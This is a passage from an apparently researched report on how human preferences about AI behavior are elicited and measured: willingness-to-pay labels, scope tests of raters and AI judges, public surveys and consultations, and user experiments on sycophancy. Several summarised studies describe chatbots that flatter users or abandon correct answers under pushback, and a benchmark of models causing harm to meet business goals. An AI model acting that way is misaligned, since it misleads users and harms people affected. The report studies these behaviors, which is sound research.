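| Favors the reply the labeler preferred | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, weighted by importance as an AI judged it | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
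| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

As one would hope, there are small gains where the stakes are higher and a loss on style. But there are no margins of error, and the "55 percent more wins" that Whitfill and Slocum report on Arena-Hard is an increase of 2.1 percentage points. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior. The advantage in the second row ranges from 4 to 28 points across the three penalties they tried. The experiment is a reason to collect more data of this kind, but it isn't good evidence of how large the benefit would be.

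### Would these answers satisfy the critics of contingent valuation?

Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of hypothetical payments by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, which they summarize as showing that real and hypothetical payments are "not majorly dissimilar." The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments in that analysis fits this description, but the much higher mean doesn't.

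If labelers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, dividing by the variation in their answers would cancel out the exaggeration. Exaggeration that varies between items, as it did with price in the football-ticket experiment, is a problem. If labelers exaggerate more for expensive improvements, training will give those improvements too much weight. If they ignore how much is at stake, as the bird study's respondents may have, training will give the most important improvements too little weight.

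The labelers also had little reason to work out what a better reply was worth. They earned about $15 an hour, plus accuracy bonuses based on how well their answers matched other labelers', which rewarded guessing what others would say. Each training example came from a single labeler, and on a small shared set the labelers' answers matched about 67 percent of the time. Some of the amounts weren't in money, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting the value of one improvement to 1 and asking labelers to value the others relative to it. They pooled both kinds of amounts.

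The labelers were asked what they personally would spend to get the better reply. None of them would take the medicine that a bad reply recommended, so the question leaves out most of the harm when a reply endangers someone else. Answers depend on who the question is about. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, 79 percent of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves.

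Whitfill and Slocum call willingness to pay "a well-established tool from experimental economics" and cite Carson and Hanemann in support. They don't cite Kahneman, Diamond, Hausman or Desvousges, so a reader would not learn that economists have argued for decades about whether people's answers about what they would pay measure value.

They didn't run a scope test, though it would be easy to do. One group could see a reply that tells one patient the wrong dose of a drug, and another could see the same mistake in a leaflet for 10,000 patients. If both groups would pay about the same to correct it, the amounts don't reflect the number of people at risk.

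Whitfill and Slocum didn't run an adding-up test either, though their experiment with whole models comes close. It checks whether the amounts for three prompts, added together, favor the model the labeler prefers. This is a weak check. Suppose a labeler would pay $10 for Model A's reply to one prompt and $1 for each of Model B's replies to the other two. The sum favors Model A by $8. If the labeler would pay only $2 to have Model A instead of Model B, the amounts fail an adding-up test but still pass this check.

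### Do ratings respond to how many people are harmed?

Nobody seems to have published a scope test on people who rate AI replies, or on the reward models that developers fit to their ratings, by varying either the number of people harmed or the probability of harm. The closest studies either vary something else or test AI models making their own decisions.

*PluriHarms* (2026), the source of the harm ratings discussed earlier, used prompts written to range from harmless to very harmful. People's average ratings followed the intended level fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. This suggests that raters respond to severity, broadly defined. But the prompts differed in many ways at once, so the result doesn't show what raters would do if only the number of victims changed.

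A forum post, *scope insensitivity in juries*, quotes the abstract of a study in which participants thought a crime was less severe when it had more victims. Juries also set lower punitive damages in ten years of real verdicts when negligence had harmed more people. Those cases may have differed in other ways, so the laboratory study is better evidence. Neither group was rating AI, but raters may react the same way if they picture one victim instead of a crowd.

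There is more evidence on AI models, which developers also use as judges in place of human raters. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, asked 16 models how much of $5 they would donate to people in need. As the number of people rose from one to 3 million, the average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38. Two models ignored the number. Giving the same amount would have been reasonable, since $5 buys no more help when more people need it, but giving less is harder to justify.

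Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. They fitted curves to the ratings. Each curve's exponent works much like scope elasticity, and an exponent of 1 means that doubling the money doubles the rating. When nine models rated each amount in a separate conversation, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of those models rated all the amounts together, their exponents rose from about 0.2 or less to between 0.87 and 0.98.

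An informal early test, *does chat gpt display scope insensitivity*, found something similar with a business problem. An older OpenAI model recommended the same spending whenever the problem affected more than a quarter of a company's staff. But when all the questions were in one conversation, it recommended more spending for larger problems.

These two results suggest that an AI judge should see serious and trivial mistakes side by side before it scores them. They don't prove the joint ratings are right, because a model that sees all the amounts at once may just spread its answers evenly over the scale. It might do the same with a list of mistakes that were all trivial. Marks and Vollberg studied money, and nobody has shown that ratings of harm behave the same way.

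AI models do sometimes respond to the stakes. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models will cause harm to reach a business goal, models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more harmful. Models can also respond too strongly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma about whether to ban a user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm the user might cause, people moved moderately toward a ban, while some models reversed their answer completely.

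Probability has had even less attention than the number of victims. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) offers a suitable design. It asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, and set civilian deaths and the chance of success independently to low or high, so the effect of each can be estimated. Developers could give human raters replies that vary in the same way.

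### Other ways to record strength

Rating scales are the most familiar alternative. Their main problem is that raters, whether people or models, use them differently from one another. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how AI can harm disabled people, four raters put the categories of harm in almost the same order, but their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. The problem can be much worse with AI judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the trained human raters differed in average harshness by about 1 percent of the scale, and the AI judges by 15 to 33 percent.

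A developer can cancel out a rater's harshness by subtracting one of that rater's scores from another. The scale's upper limit is harder to correct for. If a typo takes 5 points off a reply's score out of 100, a fatal error can take off at most 20 times as much. Adding levels doesn't necessarily help. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses nine levels of error severity, each with a written description, but in a pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of them.

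Developers can also ask raters whether a reply is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared a reward model trained on such labels with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The model trained on these labels made 282 errors on a standard benchmark, while the ordinary model made 433. When they were wrong, it scored the worse reply higher by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model. The drop in errors is good evidence that the labels help. The margins may be smaller partly because the model scores all replies closer together.

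Kaufmann and colleagues try to avoid the extra question by inferring the strength of a preference from how quickly the rater chose, comparing times only within similar groups, such as picks by the same rater. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. They also infer strength from agreement among raters. Both signals could make training more efficient, but neither would separate the typo from the medical error. People spot a typo quickly and nearly all agree about it, so both methods would infer a strong preference. The score gap from a reward model has the same limitation. *WildReward* (2026) found that the model was more likely to have ranked two replies correctly when the gap was larger, so the gap measures confidence, not importance.

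The last option is for experts to decide in advance how much each kind of mistake should count. A panel of doctors and editors could decide that a dangerous dose counts as much as 1,000 typos, and raters would then only have to identify the mistakes. This puts both mistakes on one scale, and other people can see and challenge the weights. But it works only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated.

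Experts can also apply such weights badly. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of how people and AI models grade translations, found that trained experts often noticed a major error but graded it as minor. Preset weights may also be less stable. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), answers kept a clear order across repeated grading 54.1 percent of the time with preset points, and 59.5 percent with weights estimated from the grades. That small loss of stability is worth accepting for weights that somebody has thought about, because a criterion can separate answers consistently without being important.

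Expert weights therefore look like the best starting point for mistakes that could seriously hurt someone, with strength labels for everything else. Developers could check the weights against raters' views using only picks. They could ask one group whether it would rather have the AI fix one dangerous dose or ten typos, and ask other groups the same question with 1,000 typos and with 100,000. The number of typos at which most people switch to fixing the typos gives a rough ratio of how serious they consider the two mistakes. If the share choosing the typos hardly changes as the number grows, the raters are ignoring it, and developers shouldn't use the ratio.

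## Does what people say they want from AI survive a trade-off?

People's ratings of AI replies show indirectly what they want from AI. Companies and pollsters also ask them directly, usually without mentioning any drawback, so people can ask for accuracy, warmth, safety and speed all at once. When a question includes a drawback or an alternative, support for some of these wishes holds up, while support for others falls sharply. A lot depends on who would bear the drawback.

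### Wishes that cost nothing

In the PRISM study, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI how to behave before they scored any chatbot replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these instructions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned in 49 percent of the instructions, followed by friendliness and care at 23 percent, usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each, and protection from danger at 21 percent.

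The half of participants who didn't mention truth may still have cared about it. None of them asked for less of it, and the average answer was only 40 words, too short to mention everything. The same people also rated the importance of particular qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, reports averages between 86 and 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. So truthfulness was the clear favorite in people's short written answers, but level with fluency when they could give everything a high score. Writing a short answer forces a mild trade-off, though people may write whatever comes to mind first.

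People also meant different things by truth. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted views that were unpopular or politically incorrect. A reply that gave only the expert consensus on a disputed question would please those who wanted consensus and look like censorship to those who wanted unpopular views.

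Other requests conflict with truthfulness. One participant acknowledged that AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way." Of the 15 percent who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57 percent wanted it to be humanlike and 33 percent didn't. Some set conditions, for example that the AI should sound human only when asked. The question had encouraged such conditions by suggesting that an AI might behave differently in professional work than in storytelling.

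The percentages are rough, because a second person who coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first coder. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also conclude too much from the percentages. They write that AI models still make things up despite clear demand for accuracy, and take this as a sign that developers' methods fail to identify what people want. But a developer may know that people want accuracy and not know how to provide it.

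Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has collected far more wishes. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. It asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, a question that involves no trade-off. About 19 percent mainly wanted to do better work, and 14 percent each wanted personal growth or help managing daily life. When asked what could go wrong, 27 percent mentioned unreliable answers, 12 percent too many restrictions, and 11 percent an AI that agrees with people too readily.

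Follow-up questions changed some of the answers. People who began by asking for help with email said they wanted more time with their families once Claude asked what that help would make possible. They may have wanted this all along, or it may be what people say when asked for a deeper reason.

The interviews can't show what the public wants. The participants already used Claude and had found enough value in AI to continue, so the interviews mostly missed people who had tried it and given up. Claude also asked about hopes first, then about developments that would go against them. Many participants saw trade-offs. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about depending on it. But Claude didn't ask how much support they would give up to avoid becoming dependent.

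### Adding a cost

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, designed a survey around this problem. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 2,036 Americans completed it online in January and February 2026. They rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, reconsidered them with trade-offs attached, and then chose between competing positions.

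Support for accountability and verification barely fell when the question named a downside. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 87 percent still called accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies," and 86 percent said the same of verification "even if it slows innovation." These trade-offs are easy to accept, although Fathom treats them as the real test of these priorities. Most respondents don't pay a company's legal bills, and slower innovation could mean a delay of a week or of ten years. The Alaska survey, by comparison, stated how much tax each household would pay. Fathom could have named a higher subscription price, or a delay of one year to some respondents and five years to others, and checked whether support fell.

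The either/or questions are harder because supporting one position means giving up the other. The table includes a similar question from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey report with data from August 2026.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure work keeps its meaning and security | Let market forces decide | 66% | 23% | Fathom |
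| Strict regulation because of AI's risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% | Rutgers |
| Shared decisions about AI | Leave decisions to companies | 53% | 35% | Fathom |
| Public AI infrastructure | Private companies | 50% | 37% | Fathom |
| International coordination on AGI | Full US control over its own AI | 49% | 41% | Fathom |

The first option won every time, but many more people opposed it than oppose a good aim when asked about it alone. For example, when Rutgers asked whether employers, companies and schools should disclose their use of AI to evaluate people, fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

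The preference for caution seems to hold even when it means slower progress. Gallup found that Americans would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. Support is much weaker when caution means giving up national control. In Fathom's survey, 83 percent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better, with no trade-off mentioned. Support for international cooperation was 47 percent, and it fell to 34 percent when the United States would have to give up some control.

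That 34 percent is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where 49 percent chose coordination over full US control. The questions were worded differently, so people didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Still, the pattern resembles the bets where people choose one but put a higher price on the other. A government could read one answer as support for an international agreement and the other as a warning against it.

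Responses on child safety showed a similar pattern. Axios reports that 90 percent thought it important to verify AI products for children as safe before anyone uses them. But when the alternative was a faster release with continued monitoring, Fathom found the public split. The people who chose monitoring still cared about children, since monitoring protects them too. They may have endorsed the first statement because the question gave them no other way to express that concern.

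Surveys can also make people choose by limiting the number of answers. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, this time from the general public, and asked them to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for AI companies got 47 percent, putting safety before growth got 44 percent, and slowing development got 27 percent. Compared with Fathom's 83 percent, support for a slowdown looks widespread but weak. The comparison is loose, because someone who ranks slowing development fourth may still support it, and Fathom asked only about AGI.

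### Passengers and pedestrians

Unlike these questions, research on self-driving cars asked people to imagine putting themselves at risk. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) described a car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. If swerving would save ten pedestrians, 76 percent of participants thought it was the more moral choice. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, so people did pay attention to scope.

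People preferred to buy a self-driving car that protected its passengers over one that would sacrifice them to save more people. The researchers asked them to imagine riding with a family member and to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the other. People were also reluctant to buy a car that the government required to minimize deaths, with a median of 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated car. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, such a law could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying them.

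Nobody bought a car, so the gap is between two things people said, and it doesn't show what they would buy. But both purchase questions were equally hypothetical, so a general tendency to exaggerate can't easily explain why people were so much less willing to buy one of the cars. The answers also don't have to contradict each other, since a parent can believe that passengers ought to accept the risk and still admit being unwilling to accept it with their own child in the car.

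A manufacturer that asked people only what a car should morally do would build one that few people said they would buy, while asking only about purchases would ignore the interests of pedestrians, who aren't its customers. AI developers face the same conflict whenever a user wants help with something that could hurt somebody else.

The Moral Machine, a website from a group that included the same three researchers, forced visitors to choose who should die in a crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analyzed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare the young over the old and people of higher status over those of lower status.

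Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) objected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the format produced this apparent preference for inequality. When they let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, people overwhelmingly wanted it to ignore age, gender and status. Awad and colleagues defended their approach in a reply in the same journal.

A forced choice stops people from using equal treatment to avoid an unpleasant ranking, and a car whose brakes have failed still has to go somewhere. But equal treatment can also be a workable policy, because a rule such as "stay in your lane" determines where the car goes without considering anyone's age. The forced choice shows which way people lean if the car must take age into account, but it can't show that they want it to.

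Choices between AI replies are limited in the same way, because raters can only pick from what the models wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the replies of 21 leading models, and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' replies. If every reply takes the same side of a dispute, a rater who wanted the other side can't show it by choosing among them.

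The difference between a passenger's view and a pedestrian's view also appears in opinion polls about AI. In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 American adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62 percent saw more benefits and 10 percent disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31 percent saw more benefits and 39 percent disagreed.

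Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. Its data can't establish that, because people who already dislike AI may be more likely to think about lost jobs and surveillance. A better test would ask a random half of respondents to consider their own lives and the other half to consider society.

### A thousand people and a rulebook

Public consultations give people more reason to think about trade-offs, because their answers may become rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). A constitution here is a list of principles for training an AI.

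Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they told participants that the process would produce rules to train a chatbot, and that the researchers wanted the chatbot to act in line with the public's values. The 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI.

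Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things," and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Software then divided the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. A statement's score was the two groups' agreement rates multiplied together, and it needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. Agreement of 86 percent in both groups was just enough, while a statement with 95 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other scored 0.67 and was excluded.

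This rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also favors statements that nobody has a reason to oppose. Agreeing with one statement didn't limit a participant's other votes, so they could vote for friendliness, honesty and caution without saying which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model. They see the low level of disagreement as a sign of common ground, and some of it probably is, but people might disagree more about what a friendly AI should say to someone with a bad business plan.

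About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one test model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and raters found the two models about equally helpful. The public's constitution was used only for a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility, to the constitution for Claude 3, according to the model card it published in 2024.

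OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked people to judge replies instead of principles. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had already led to some changes. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), another group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. The announcement doesn't report what OpenAI told them about how it would use their answers, so it is hard to know whether they saw themselves as voters, advisers or paid raters.

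OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The model had been trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the Spec said, which weakens this result as support for the Spec. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

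OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, includes the old and new wording of one rule that OpenAI changed. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new version clarifies this rule more than it changes it. It allows such content when it is written for a broad audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign.

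OpenAI did not adopt two of the more ambitious requests. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, and that OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

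The political example shows why OpenAI might reasonably overrule the people it consulted. Each participant ranks a single persuasive message, but a company that allows such messages may allow millions. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behavior in isolation, for instance by considering erotica but not children's safety. OpenAI's staff therefore made the trade-offs after the public had answered. Participants might have reached the same decision if they had seen the same risks, but nobody asked them, and OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with them.

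*Decentralising LLM Alignment (2025)* criticizes earlier participatory projects for giving the people they consulted no power over the final model. "No power" is a little strong, since some projects did change some rules, but the companies decided which rules to change. That arrangement hasn't changed much. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

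OpenAI has also tried to find out which values lie behind people's rankings. For its CoVal dataset, participants listed what a good reply to a particular prompt should do and avoid. A developer can learn from these lists that one person prefers a reply for its neutrality and another for its guidance. But a participant can list both, so the developer would still need to know which matters more when a reply can't provide both.

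### Who has a stake in the answer?

People have more reason to answer honestly when they think their answer may influence the outcome and the outcome will affect them. The four groups whose opinions shape AI differ on both points. The last column of the table is an inference from their incentives, since nobody seems to have asked all four the same question.

| Who answers | Does the answer change anything? | Who bears the result? | Which way does that push the answer? |
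|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Yes, as a small part of the training data | Users, and people affected by what users do | Toward quick judgments and whatever the employer rewards |
| User who rates a reply | Perhaps, if the developer trains on it | The user, other users and outsiders | Toward what pleases the user now, even at someone else's expense |
| Survey respondent | Rarely, and only by influencing a company or government | The whole public | Toward supporting every good aim, especially if others pay for it |
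| Consulted citizen | Sometimes, if the company agrees | All users and outsiders, perhaps including the citizen | Toward rules that suit the citizen, or demands that leave room for compromise |

Paid raters probably have the most direct influence and the least at stake. They can lose pay or work for rating badly, which usually means departing from the instructions or disagreeing with other raters. A rater who thinks the instructions overvalue politeness therefore has good reason to keep that view out of the ratings.

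Users are in the passenger's position. They know better than anyone whether a reply was useful to them, but they have little reason to mark it down for harming a stranger. They may also miss later harm to themselves. For example, a user who likes a wrong answer about taxes will probably rate it before finding out that it was wrong.

A poll respondent who expects their answer to have no effect can support safety, innovation and national control all at once. One who expects politicians to read the results may exaggerate to get their attention. In either case, a large majority for a slowdown doesn't show how long a delay people would accept.

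Citizens in a consultation have more reason to be careful, but also more reason to be strategic. Someone who wants slightly fewer refusals might rank the most permissive reply first, expecting the company to move only part of the way. A binding yes-or-no vote on a single rule would remove that motive, but it wouldn't make voters bear the consequences of their choice. In North Scituate, a villager who voted for the water supply was also voting to pay for it. But someone who never asks an AI for political messages or erotica loses nothing by voting to ban them, and someone who wants them would bear only a small part of any harm from allowing them.

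## Do users choose the AI behavior they say they want?

People ask AI for truthfulness more than for anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people most often rejected AI influence over users' opinions, a category that included bias. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism, so people who mean what they say would be expected to avoid sycophantic AI.

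In experiments, people mostly rate chatbots that agree with them above chatbots that challenge them. But ordinary chatbots already agree with users a lot, and making them even more agreeable doesn't seem to make people like them more.

### Priorities and ratings from the same people

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared how 1,396 PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities with how they later scored 29,347 replies. Up to four models answered each opening message, so the researchers could compare replies to the same message.

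Researchers used software to measure features of each reply that were meant to match seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. People who gave a quality high priority in the survey did not favor replies that scored higher on the matching feature. Features the survey did not cover, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as the matching features were.

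Part of this gap probably comes from the software, because simple text features are a poor guide to truth. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who prioritized a quality did favor replies from models that others thought were strong on it. Specific requests also matched behavior. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

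A person's priorities and past ratings did little to help predict what that person would choose. Information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points. Half of the participants had six or fewer conversations, which provided little data about each of them.

People may care more about agreement than they say. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average and the importance of reflecting their own values at 54.2, the lowest of the seven ratings. When they later explained why they had chosen a reply, they rated factuality at 79.4 and values at 67.0, so the difference shrank from about 34 points to 12. This is weak evidence, because about three-fifths of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, where people's own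 values would naturally matter more, and because participants could skip reasons that didn't apply.

People may also state their preferences sincerely but describe them badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written instructions, partly because they struggled to put them into words. They often didn't recognize which method worked better for them, and many let the less accurate AI decide for them.

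### Agreement compared with disapproval

The best-known experiments on sycophancy are in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined having written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict, and rated its quality. On average, they rated the sycophantic replies 9 percent higher. In a repeat with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, and the difference was about 15 percent.

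In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot again rated the replies 9 percent higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. They also came away about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

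These differences are fairly small, given how different the two chatbots were. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other to treat them as the opposite. Nobody had established who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have rated the disapproving chatbot lower because it was unfair. That explanation works less well for the imagined conflicts, where most people outside the dispute had sided against the user.

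Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between agreement and criticism.

Even so, the results suggest how people who ask for honesty can end up rewarding flattery. Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot often called it "objective," "fair" or "honest," and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the disapproving one. They may have wanted an honest opinion and believed they had received it. If so, they misjudged the reply, and a developer would be wrong to treat their ratings as evidence that people don't care about honesty.

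### Choosing among three chatbots

In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, labeled only A, B and C. They talked to a sycophantic chatbot that supported their views, one that stayed impartial and one that questioned those views. All three had the same instructions about tone. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

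Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the chatbots detectably affected their preferences. Forty-five percent preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side. If a developer gave everyone the most popular option, nearly half of users would get one they had just turned down.

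Another of the studies asked 228 people what support they wanted when they needed advice. People who answered about a friend, partner or relative put much more weight on understanding and validation than people who answered about an AI. Both groups valued information about equally. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one reported more understanding and validation, but there was no significant difference in the information they reported getting. So people expect understanding and validation mainly from those close to them, but many still prefer a chatbot that provides them.

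These preferences can be consistent, since a person may want accuracy about medicines and understanding about a breakup. Participants were also stating a preference when they picked a chatbot, since the paper doesn't describe any further conversation with the one they chose.

### More agreement than usual

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one, which none of the experiments above did. The study tested four versions of one OpenAI model. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to be supportive, one mildly and the other even at the expense of the facts.

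They first tested the four versions on standard questions. On one set of opinion questions, the baseline already gave answers matching the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, versus 54.8 percent for the objective version. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. The table shows how often each version still had the right answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one. It also shows how much higher people rated each version than the objective version on five-point scales.

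| Version | Correct after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the objective version less than the baseline, and they also trusted it less. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline, even though one of them abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

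The experiment doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions that the participants never saw, and the policy questions they discussed have no agreed answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment helps a little, because they wrote each reply in both a warm and a machine-like style. Style had no detectable effect on quality ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the disagreement itself.

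Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. So the criticism led to more work without a measurable benefit, at least for two short emails.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the only one of these experiments in which choices had consequences. Its 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident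 in their leaning.

After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted to use the same chatbot again or a different one. For 1 percent of participants, one of these answers determined which chatbot they got in a later conversation. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again. They also rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales.

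The drop in demand is uncertain, since the data fit anything from a drop of about 3 points to no change. But they are good evidence against a strong demand for extra flattery. The question was able to detect other preferences, since people were more than 5 points more likely to want a newer model again than an older one.

People had little reason to think hard about the question, because an answer had a 1 percent chance of affecting a conversation of about three minutes. The sports card experiments don't show whether people take a choice seriously at odds that low.

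Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent when it was given the extra instruction. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot moved decisions away from people's first leanings. The difference between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would grow. People also made smaller errors on tasks with a right answer, probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions facts they had overlooked. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference barely changed.

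Different comparisons may explain why this seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a sycophantic chatbot makes people surer they are right. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that told people they were wrong, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also say that sycophancy may do more harm when people's pride is involved, and an argument with a friend involves pride more than a tax calculation does.

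### Do the results fit together?

The experiments measured different things. A quality rating measures how people felt about a reply. Stating an intention to return, like promising to donate, requires no sacrifice, unlike making a choice with consequences.

| Study | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Rating of the more agreeable one | Stated intention or choice | Choice with consequences |
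|---|---|---|---|---|---|
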